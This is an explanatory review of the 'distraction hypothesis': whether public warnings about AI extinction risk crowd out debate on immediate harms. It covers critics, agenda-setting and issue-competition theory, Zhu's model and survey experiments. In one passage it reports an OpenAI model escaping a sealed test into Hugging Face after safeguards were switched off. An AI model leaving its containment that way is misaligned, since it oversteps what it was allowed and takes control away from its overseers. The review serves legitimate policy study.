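# Whether public warnings about extreme AI risk crowd out other policy debates

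## The claim that extinction warnings displace other debates

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers should come first. Some focus on immediate harms, which AI already causes or soon will, such as biased decisions, fraud, job loss, surveillance and danger to children. Others focus on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The scenario they discuss most involves superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Since 2023, critics, many of them from the first group, have argued that extinction warnings divert attention, legislation and money needed to address immediate harms. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis.

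Academics tend to call the two camps "AI ethics" and "AI safety". An essay on Schneier on Security, the blog of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, calls them "reformers" and "doomsayers". Its examples of the reformers' concerns include racist policing, hiring systems that mark down feminine-coded résumés, and traumatic, badly paid contract work in Kenya for OpenAI.

The other camp's best-known document is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. In it, the group asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of its rival Anthropic and many academics signed it, but most leaders of the AI ethics field did not. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues called these leaders' signatures "conspicuously missing"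 in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay from the same year.

### The critics' case

The complaint is slightly older than the statement. Earlier that May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google and began to warn that AI could destroy humanity. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee, answered him in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She said such talk was "distracting us from what’s real on the ground", above all from the fact that a handful of corporations control the technology. She also objected to his use of the word "existential". Google had fired Timnit Gebru in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalised people, and Hinton had told CNN that her concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker was stunned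 that anyone could say this of harms that fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers.

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who studies bias in facial recognition, criticised the focus on existential risk in her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues faulted her critique as unclear for moving between lethal weapons, fatal outcomes for individuals and structural violence without distinguishing them. Whittaker's answer to Hinton suggests that the critics may instead be disputing who gets to decide what counts as existential.

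In late June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Its central charge, which Price (2024) quotes in a reply titled *Big bang, low bar*, was that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

Most of these statements assert that the warnings are a distraction without explaining how. Richards and two other Montreal academics, writing with Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, do explain it. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws in a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. Attention is also limited, and it concentrates on the same subjects because people take cues from one another. Extinction has an unfair advantage in this competition because an infinite loss multiplied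 by any probability above zero is still infinite. Anyone who reasons this way will rank extinction above every smaller harm, however unlikely it is. Rules written with superintelligence in mind may also fit present problems badly. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might hold back a runaway system but also get in the way of rules for transparency or against monopolies.

Richards and colleagues concluded from this that putting existential risk first may weaken work on known harms, but that "The converse is not true." Scarce attention alone doesn't support this asymmetry, because if attention is finite, an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on superintelligence. The conclusion also depends on their claim that work on present problems lowers the risk of extinction, because every path to disaster runs through checkpoints, such as autonomous weapons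 or a fully automated economy, where people could step in. A reader who doubts this claim about checkpoints would still see each kind of work as taking resources from the other. They also concede that talk of rogue superintelligence could have the opposite effect by drawing policymakers to AI safety in general.

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) offers a different mechanism that does not depend on anything being scarce, in which misinformation and threats to privacy "look inconsequential when stacked up against human annihilation". If that is right, people who read about extinction should worry less about these other problems. Hoes and Gilardi later looked for such a drop in survey experiments and did not find one.

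Critics made the argument again in September 2026, after the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon set off a wave of news about extinction. By then they were naming more issues that they said were being displaced. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, pointed to data centres and AI in war, and found the timing suspicious because public opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, named fraud, child-abuse imagery, copyright infringement and political deepfakes.

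Ball added that doom stories misplace the blame. After an OpenAI model got out of a sealed test and into the data platform Hugging Face, reporters widely described it as having "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI's engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In a case like this, the topic stays in the news, but readers lose sight of the company's responsibility.

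Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, that November. Mollick takes the danger seriously ("Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse"), but he sees a lack of debate about how policy could encourage firms to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them, and about what AI could do for schools and health care. Most critics leave out neglected benefits like these.

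### Motive and effect

Some critics make a harsher charge, that companies promote talk of extinction because it benefits them. Gebru, who later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that technology leaders market their systems as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling investors how important their work is.

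This is a claim about why people issue the warnings, whereas the distraction hypothesis is about what the warnings do, and either could be true without the other. A company that wants to distract the public might fail, and a frightened, honest engineer might distract it without meaning to. Several of the critics focus on the effects. Ball thinks that Coxon acted in good faith, Richards and colleagues assume that most of the researchers who raise the alarm are sincere, and Lennard considers it a waste of time to speculate about what the executives believe. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also accepts that some people at the leading AI companies believe what they say, but judges that a decade of such talk has mainly made those companies richer and more powerful.

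Internal documents and lobbying records could help to settle the question of motive, but not whether anyone was distracted. Using extinction warnings to avoid regulation would also be risky because, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, a company that frightens people about its own product is likely to get more regulation. That objection has less force against Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), who expected regulation to come and feared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that the industry's proposals for it would "further cement their power". Critics often use "distraction" both for this fear of the wrong kind of regulation and for the *Nature* editors' fear of too little, though a count of new laws could support only the editors' concern.

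### What defenders reply

One answer is that the two sets of concerns reinforce each other. In TIME's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argued that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Price asked why anyone should have to choose, since regulators must deal with both and decisions made now will limit later options. The concerns can also support a single demand, as in Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, which cites extinction and other catastrophic harms in arguing against leaving AI to private companies.

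Addressing present harms and reducing existential risk align only up to a point, and defenders admit some of the limits. Price grants that time and money are finite. Swoboda and colleagues give an example where the priorities differ. Removing bias and toxic language from training data makes sense as a remedy for present harms, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to reduce that risk.

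The other answer is that the disagreement is really about how likely the risks are. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a crude standard he uses commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and says that a technology that might kill everyone should have to be safer than that. The estimates in circulation are far higher. Hinton's, according to Fortune (2026), is 10% to 20%, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Ball replies that Hubinger's figure seems made up. Price defends such numbers by saying that risk managers often have nothing better than rough expert judgement. He recalls that before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while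 its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

Richards and colleagues compare rogue superintelligence to an asteroid strike, a real but improbable danger on which the world sensibly spends little. Even a small diversion of effort is a waste if they are right about the odds, but a large one might be worthwhile if Hinton is right. The odds determine only whether displacement would be justified, so people who disagree completely about extinction could still agree on whether displacement happens. Not every critic thinks the odds are the main issue. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the real objection is to the framing, because the AI industry has set the terms of the debate.

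An essay from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that policymakers and researchers should give most of their time to the more urgent risks, especially as resources shrink, but that policymakers still need to understand the existential threat.

### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them academic philosophers, tried to turn the newspaper version of the claim into a formal argument. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Their reconstruction, the Distraction Argument, goes as follows.

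1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation. It lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks. And it leads politicians to aim their proposals at AI that may exist one day.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI does today.

The conclusion, that talk of existential risk distracts from those harms, follows directly. Anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

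The first premise is plainly empirical, since it consists of four causal claims. The second also depends on a factual assumption, though it looks like a point of logic. Swoboda and colleagues find that it assumes attention and resources are zero-sum, so that whatever one issue gains, another must lose. That may hold for a parliament's calendar but not for a person's worries.

For each of the four effects, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that the warnings caused this, and a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success led to both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in policy debates because they are already rich and powerful, and executives in tobacco and energy usually played risks down. Companies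 also talk about present harms. Google's chief executive, for example, called its own system's biased images "unacceptable". As for politicians, the governor of California signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

They concluded that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported", though they allow that some distraction may occur. Their evidence is a handful of examples from 2024 and earlier, which is thin support for a conclusion either way. The veto is a weak example of warnings failing to displace other debates, because California's legislature had already spent time on the bill. They also report that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, but it might have grown more without the warnings.

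### What would count as crowding out

Crowding out happens when attention to one issue leaves another with less attention, support, law or money than it would otherwise have had. The relevant comparison is with what would have happened without the warnings, which last year's level can only approximate.

Suppose newspapers print 100 stories about AI a week, 5 of them on extinction. After the warnings, they print 200 a week, 40 of them on extinction. The number of stories on other AI topics rises from 95 to 160, even though their share of the coverage falls from 95% to 80%.

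| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All AI stories per week | 100 | 200 |
| Stories on extinction | 5 | 40 |
| Other AI stories (volume) | 95 | 160 |
| Other AI stories (share of the total) | 95% | 80% |

An issue's share is its fraction of all attention, and its volume is the absolute amount. A critic of the warnings can correctly say that the other stories' share fell by 15 percentage points, and a defender that their volume rose by more than two thirds. Neither figure shows whether the warnings crowded out other stories, because that depends on how many the papers would have printed in the later week without the warnings. If new products and scandals would have produced 180, the warnings displaced 20 stories, even though coverage grew sharply. If they would have produced 140, the warnings brought in 20 extra stories, an effect opposite to crowding out that political scientists call issue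 attraction.

Researchers can't directly observe how much coverage other AI issues would have received without extinction warnings, so they have to estimate it. This is hard because a single cause, such as the release of ChatGPT, can increase coverage of both extinction and other AI issues. The two will then rise together whether or not extinction stories are displacing some of the others.

The example also shows how the warnings could reduce coverage of subjects other than AI. Richards and colleagues worried about attention to climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration, as well as to AI's immediate harms. Suppose the newspapers have a fixed number of pages, and that without the warnings they would have run 185 AI stories, 5 of them on extinction. With the warnings they ran 200, including 40 on extinction. The 35 additional extinction stories then displaced 20 other AI stories and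 15 stories on other subjects. A study that looked only at AI coverage would miss those 15.

### Five claims in one

"Distraction" covers at least five different losses, and each leaves its own kind of trace.

1. People's concern, meaning how worried they say they are about an immediate harm when someone asks. Concern differs from salience, which is how high an issue ranks among everything a person has in mind. Someone can stay just as worried about job loss and stop thinking of it first.
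2. Media and public attention, which shows up in news stories and online searches. This is Mollick's complaint.
3. Legislative time: the bills, hearings and votes that go to one problem when they could have gone to another. Here the limit that Richards and colleagues describe is at its most literal.
4. Money and staff, including grants, donations and the careers of researchers.
5. The choices of advocacy groups, which decide what to campaign on and whether to treat the other camp as allies or rivals.

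Warnings could affect news coverage, legislation, public concern and funding differently, so a result for one does not carry over to the others. Extinction might dominate the news while a committee finishes a law on deepfakes, or voters might keep worrying about bias while foundations move their money elsewhere. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 article with Lazar and Howard, later made a similar distinction between individual opinions and the coalitions that influence policy. He said publicly that he had come to think the distraction argument was wrong about both.

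## Theories of how issues compete for attention

Richards and colleagues' case against extinction warnings depends on attention being scarce. Researchers in journalism and political science have studied that idea since the early 1970s, using issues such as pollution, war and recession. Most conclude that issues compete, but researchers have also found cases in which news about one issue raised interest in another. Their explanations lead to different predictions about AI.

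### How the news sets priorities

Agenda-setting is the process by which an issue's prominence in the news influences how important people think it is, rather than their opinion on it. Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" at telling them what to think about. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested this during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly chosen a candidate, and asked which two or three things the government should concentrate on, whatever the politicians were saying. They also categorized the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and television networks that supplied almost all of the town's political news.

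Voters' priorities matched those in the news almost perfectly. The correlation between an issue's prominence in the news and its importance to voters was 0.967 for major news items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Another possible explanation was that voters read mostly about their own candidate and picked up his priorities. McCombs and Shaw tested this with the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their own side.

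McCombs and Shaw warned that the correlations did not prove that the media set the agenda. Editors may have been following their readers, or both may have been reacting to the same events. The comparison covered only five main issues, and a near-perfect correlation is easier to get with so few. Later research found weaker but still substantial correlations. In an overview of the field, McCombs put most of them at 0.50 or higher, and reported 0.78 between news magazines' coverage during the 1960s and the problems Americans named in Gallup polls.

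Agenda-setting theory alone implies that more news about extinction will make extinction more salient. To predict how that news affects attention to biased hiring software, a theory must also account for how much attention is available overall.

### Why attention runs short

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how the American public loses interest in domestic problems through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle."

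1. A bad situation exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that someone can fix the problem quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the way things are.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored. By then another issue has usually reached the second stage, and its novelty draws them away.
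5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the excitement almost always survive.

Crowding out explains only part of this decline. The newer issue speeds up the fourth stage, but people are already losing interest because the problem has turned out to be hard. Downs thought the cycle was most likely for problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not exciting in themselves. Biased decisions by software fit this description well. If Downs is right, we should expect public interest in them to fade even without warnings about extinction.

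*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) examines how many problems compete for attention at once. It describes newspapers, legislatures and other places of public discussion as "public arenas", each with a finite carrying capacity, the number of issues it can handle at one time. A problem's promoters compete to get it into an arena and then have to supply enough drama to keep it there. Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes Geels and Penna on the resulting hierarchy, in which a few problems have "celebrity status", a larger number survive because professionals and activists keep working on them, and most remain on the margins.

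In this model, arenas are linked as well as limited in capacity. A newspaper series can lead to a hearing, which gives the newspaper more to report. This feedback can make attention to a problem grow quickly until it reaches the arenas' limits or the problem meets stronger competition.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, collected evidence on how tight the limits on attention are. A US network news programme had about 22 minutes without commercials, enough for 12 to 15 stories. The front page of the *New York Times* usually had room for eight stories and a photograph. When pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five. Politicians often preferred "to deal with one problem at a time", in the words of the political scientist Robert Eyestone.

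Cable channels and specialist newsletters were already adding space for news in 1992. Zhu argued that they increased the amount of material, but that there was little evidence of more issues reaching the news and that people had no more time to follow them. He considered the audience's limit the most fundamental, because a public that cannot follow many issues at once restricts what the rest of the system can handle. The internet has since removed most of the limits on space, but his point about the audience still holds.

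### A zero-sum model

Zhu thought that early agenda-setting researchers had implicitly assumed a zero-sum contest because they ranked issues, and an issue can move up a ranking only if another moves down. Later researchers followed one issue at a time over months or years. Their statistics were better, but they ignored competition between issues. In a preliminary test, Zhu found that leaving out competing issues exaggerated the effect of an issue's own coverage by 30% to 78%.

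His model puts the rivals back. It predicts how much the salience of an issue will change from one period to the next:

ΔP = b × Σ(M × Qᵢ) − c × Σ(Nᵢ × P)

- P is the issue's own salience, the percentage of people who name it as the most important problem, and ΔP is the change in that percentage.
- M is the amount of news about the issue.
- Qᵢ is the salience of each rival issue, and Nᵢ is the amount of news about that rival.
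- Σ means adding up the results for all the rivals.
- b and c are constants, estimated from data, that set the strength of the two effects.

All the quantities on the right-hand side are from the previous period. Zhu called the first term recruitment. It represents people who switch to naming an issue because of news about it, so it depends on both the amount of that news and the number of people who had been naming something else. The second term, defection, represents people who switch away from the issue because of news about its rivals.

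In a hypothetical case with one rival, the issue gets 20 stories in a week and 10% of people name it, while the rival gets 40 stories and 30% name it. Both constants are 0.001.

- Recruitment is 0.001 × 20 × 30 = 0.6 percentage points.
- Defection is 0.001 × 40 × 10 = 0.4 percentage points.

The issue therefore rises 0.2 points to 10.2%, and the rival falls by the same amount to 29.8%. The smaller issue gains even though it gets half as much coverage, because the rival has three times as many people to lose.

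If the coverage stays the same, the gains shrink each week and eventually stop. Recruitment and defection balance when the issue reaches 13.3% and the rival 26.7%. The issue then has a third of their combined 40%, which matches its share of their combined coverage. Doubling the news about both would bring them to these levels sooner but would not change the levels. With equal constants, then, an issue's long-run salience depends on its share of the coverage rather than the amount.

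### Deficit, war and recession

Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the economic recession over 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991. He measured salience with 16 national polls that asked people to name the country's most important problem, and estimated values between polls by linear interpolation. For coverage, he counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on the evening news of ABC, CBS and NBC.

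A positive recruitment coefficient means that news drew people to the issue it covered, and a negative one means that it sent them to the other issue. If the issues were purely competitive, all six of the coefficients he estimated should be positive and statistically significant (too large to put down to chance).

| News about | People who had named | Coefficient | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
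| Deficit | War | 0.53 | Yes |
| War | Deficit | 0.47 | Yes |
| Deficit | Recession | −0.10 | Yes |
| War | Recession | −0.11 | Yes |
| Recession | Deficit | 0.05 | No |
| Recession | War | About 0.2 | No |

The deficit and the war drew public concern away from each other about equally strongly, though at different times. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and again when the allied military build-up made war look imminent, war news shifted people's concern from the deficit to the war. Deficit news shifted concern the other way mostly around the federal government shutdown in October.

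The results for the recession were different. News about the deficit or the war increased the number of people who named the recession, while recession news may have slightly reduced the number who named the other two. Zhu called this one-way attraction and argued that reporters covering the deficit or the war often speculated about the damage to the economy, so a viewer who watched a report on the Gulf could come away more worried about a recession.

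Zhu concluded that competition was still the norm because four of the six relationships had the predicted sign. That reading is generous, since two of those four were not statistically significant. By a stricter count, two relationships supported competition, two contradicted it and two were unclear.

He also acknowledged that the model treated the three issues as if they competed only with one another, although they made up only about 40% of poll responses. Someone who moved from drugs to the war could therefore be counted as having moved from the deficit. He acknowledged too that the data covered whole populations, so they could not show that any individual had switched issues. A further problem is that most of the 48 weekly figures were interpolated from only 16 polls, so they provide much less information than 48 separate measurements would.

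### Sixty years of polls

Thirty years later, Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, examined a much longer record, the Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 that asked Americans to name the most important problem. They asked whether issues usually rose at one another's expense (competition), rose and fell together (cooperation) or moved independently (coexistence). Competition was the most common relationship, and the balance between competition and cooperation did not change over the period. Because the news went from being dominated by three television networks to being dominated by social media in that time, the steady balance suggests that the main limit on attention lies in the audience, as Zhu had argued.

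The polling question produces some of this competition. A person who answers "inflation" usually does not also answer "crime", so a surge in one answer reduces the others even if nobody has become less worried about crime. These polls are therefore good evidence of salience but weak evidence of concern. In a talk the following year, *Public agenda dynamics*, Peng (2023) still described the competitive nature of the public agenda as an unsettled question among researchers.

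Pairs of issues were also more likely to compete when they involved materialist values, which centre on economic and physical security, and more likely to cooperate when they involved postmaterialist values, such as self-expression and quality of life. Job loss and fraud are materialist concerns by this definition, and so, presumably, is human extinction. Bias and surveillance are closer to the postmaterialist type. On this pattern, extinction is more likely to compete with job loss, while bias and surveillance should cooperate. It is unclear how the pattern applies to a mixed pair such as extinction and bias.

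### How one issue can help another

Issue attraction can work through the news, legislation or institutions. In the news, it often happens because two issues belong to the same category. An editor who sees that readers want stories about AI may assign a reporter to the subject, and that reporter will need something to write about in weeks without news on extinction. Readers who have learned what a chatbot is can more easily follow a story about chatbots and children. In a 1992 conference paper that Zhu cites, Hertog, Kahn and Finnegan studied coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases. All three compete for space as health stories, but their coverage was either independent or mutually reinforcing.

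The recession result requires only that reporters mention one problem while explaining another, even if the two don't share a category. This is why attraction can be one-sided. A story about superintelligence may well mention job losses, while a story about job losses has less reason to mention human extinction.

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon used the term "spillover" to describe how legislative success in one policy area makes success in a neighbouring area more likely. In one of his examples, reformers used the same arguments and many of the same allies to deregulate trucking after Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. Politicians had learned that deregulation could bring them credit, and opponents could no longer say that it had never worked. For AI, a law requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities could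 provide a model for one requiring them to report biased results.

However, spillover depends on the campaign succeeding. A long, failed campaign for a law on extinction risk from AI would use up a committee's time without setting a precedent, and might persuade its members to avoid AI for a while.

The third route is slower. Baumgartner and Jones, whose work on policy change goes back to the early 1990s, describe long periods of stability interrupted by sudden change. During a burst of attention, governments create agencies, committees and budgets that go on shaping policy after the public has lost interest. Downs had noticed this too, citing the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government created for its "War on Poverty" and which was still running programmes after poverty had faded as a national issue. Peters and Hogwood later tested the timing and reported in *In Search of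 the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) that organisational activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it.

An office that a government sets up in response to extinction warnings could also help with immediate harms, since people who know how to test a model for one dangerous behaviour can learn to test it for others. But its founding purpose may also restrict it. If the law limits the office to catastrophic risks, it will hire for those, and people who want an agency on bias will hear that the government already has an AI agency.

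### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists have suggested that worry, like attention, might be scarce. The finite pool of worry hypothesis is that when people worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The finite pool of attention hypothesis is that when people pay more attention to one threat, they pay less attention to others, whether or not they worry about them less.

Accounts of where the "finite pool of worry" idea came from differ slightly. The Association for Psychological Science credits Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer with coining the term in 1991. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, trace the hypothesis to a 1997 book chapter by the psychologist Elke Weber, who wanted to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Weber (2006) cited Linville and Fischer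 as observing that when one worry grows, concern about other risks drops, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". She used this to warn climate campaigners that frightening the public could have drawbacks.

Weber supported the idea with an experiment she ran with James Hansen and Sabine Marx. Argentine farmers faced the same planting decisions in two scenarios, one of which included a forecast of bad weather. In each scenario they rated four worries from 0 to 10: politics, climate, the cost of supplies and the price of crops. The forecast increased their worry about the climate, as expected, but their worry about politics fell, although nothing in the scenario had made the political situation safer. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

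Farmers could have given all four worries a 10 on these scales, so the result is better evidence of a limit on worry itself than a poll that makes people choose the most important problem. But it involved one profession making one type of decision, and Weber mentions a decline only in the political worry, not in the two about prices. The farmers may simply have decided that politics mattered less in a year when the weather could ruin the crop.

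The opposite hypothesis, affect generalisation, is that worry about one danger spreads to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) compares it with the finite pool of worry and describes the evidence so far as mixed, as does *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025). Much of that evidence comes from the pandemic and other events in which one threat dominated the news.

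Weber (2010), in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, described attention as scarcer than money, because nobody can save or borrow it. She also described a limit on action called the single action bias. Farmers in the early 1990s who were concerned about global warming tended to change their farming practices, change how they priced their crops, or lobby the government, but hardly any did more than one of these. Taking the first step seemed to remove their sense of danger. If people respond to AI risk in the same way, someone who signs an open letter about extinction may feel that they have dealt with AI and skip a meeting about facial recognition, even though they still disapprove of the technology.

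### Two concerns about one technology

Extinction and immediate harms are separate concerns, but both are about AI. The theories therefore have to predict how attention to immediate harms changes when extinction gains attention, and whether the attention extinction gains comes from those harms or from subjects outside AI.

| Theory | Effect of extinction warnings on AI's immediate harms | Source of the new attention |
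|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | A faster decline, if the public was already tiring of them | Whichever issues have lost their novelty |
| Public arenas | A loss wherever both need the same space | Depends on how each arena divides its space |
| Zero-sum model | A loss, in proportion to their current salience | Mostly outside AI |
| One-way attraction | A gain, if extinction stories mention them | Mostly outside AI |
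| Shared category | A gain, as interest in AI grows | Outside AI |
| Finite pool of worry | Less worry about them | All other worries |
| Affect generalisation | More worry about them | No other worry has to shrink |

The prediction from Zhu's model follows from its recruitment term. Suppose that 2% of people name one of AI's immediate harms as the country's most important problem, 60% name something unrelated to AI, such as prices or immigration, and the news carries 20 stories about extinction. With b at 0.001 again, extinction gains 0.04 percentage points from the first group and 1.2 points from the second. About 97% of its new supporters come from the second group because that group is much larger.

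Immediate harms still lose 2% of their supporters, the same proportion as the unrelated issues. The distraction hypothesis would be true in a stronger sense only if people who care about AI's immediate harms were easier to recruit than everyone else. This is plausible, since they already read about AI. If they were ten times easier to recruit, immediate harms would lose 0.4 points, a fifth of their support, and three-quarters of extinction's gains would still come from outside AI. A study could therefore find both that most of the new attention came from outside AI and that the older AI concerns lost a large share of their support.

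Whether share or volume matters also depends on which topics compete with one another. In the earlier newspaper example, stories on AI topics other than extinction rose from 95 to 160 a week, but their share of AI coverage fell. These topics should lose salience if they compete only with other AI topics, but gain it if they compete with everything in a newspaper that prints 1,000 stories a week, because their share of the whole paper rose from 9.5% to 16%.

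Editors and legislators set the boundaries within which issues compete. When a newspaper has one AI reporter, or a parliament has one technology committee, the risk of extinction from AI competes directly with algorithmic bias for attention. On a front page or in a debate on the whole legislative programme, extinction risk is more likely to displace a story about farming or a bill on housing. The same warnings could reduce the committee's attention to AI's immediate harms and, by putting AI on the front page, bring those harms more readers.

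In Hilgartner and Bosk's model, definitions of a problem compete for attention in public arenas, as do problems themselves. Story counts can miss the competition between definitions. Extinction and corporate power, for example, can be rival accounts of what is wrong with AI, and Ball's objection to the phrase "gone rogue" is about this rivalry. A newspaper might print as many stories as before about a company's failures but describe all of them as early signs of a machine takeover. Researchers would have to read the stories as well as count them to detect that change.

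## Survey experiments and message tests on AI risk

Reading about extinction should make people worry less about biased software if they have a finite pool of worry, and more if worry spreads from one danger to another. Researchers can test these predictions by showing extinction warnings to a randomly chosen group and then asking everyone the same questions. Random choice makes the groups alike in other respects, so the difference in their answers shows roughly how the warnings changed people's views. But survey experiments measure only what people think and say they would do, usually a few minutes after reading something.

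### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis on 10,800 people. They ran three studies in 2024, each with different participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

| | Date | Participants | Main ratings |
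|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the US | Capability |
| Study 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact |
| Study 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the US | Capability, likelihood and impact |

In each study, Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

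Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways:

- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it.
- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within ten years.
- Impact: how significant the effect would be if it happened.

After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realised that people's answers about capability might mix likelihood and impact. They asked about likelihood and impact separately in Study 2 and used all three ratings in Study 3.

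People in Study 3 thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were much more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. The next table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
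| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
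| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they put them on record before collecting the data. With so many tests, a few results will look significant by luck, and the adjusted P-values correct for this.

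The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In Study 1, they also made people rate it as more capable of causing immediate harms, as the theory of spreading worry predicts. This second increase was smaller in Study 3 and no longer significant after the adjustment.

Only one result points towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted P-value narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Their ratings of how likely those harms were, if anything, rose. This pattern also fits BMJ's argument, since readers who compare smaller harms with human annihilation would still expect them to happen but think they matter less.

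Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question about impact in Study 3, with more participants, and the drop did not reappear. The estimate was slightly positive, at 0.11. They concluded that they had found no consistent evidence of distraction, which fairly describes the table, though the title of their article is more definite.

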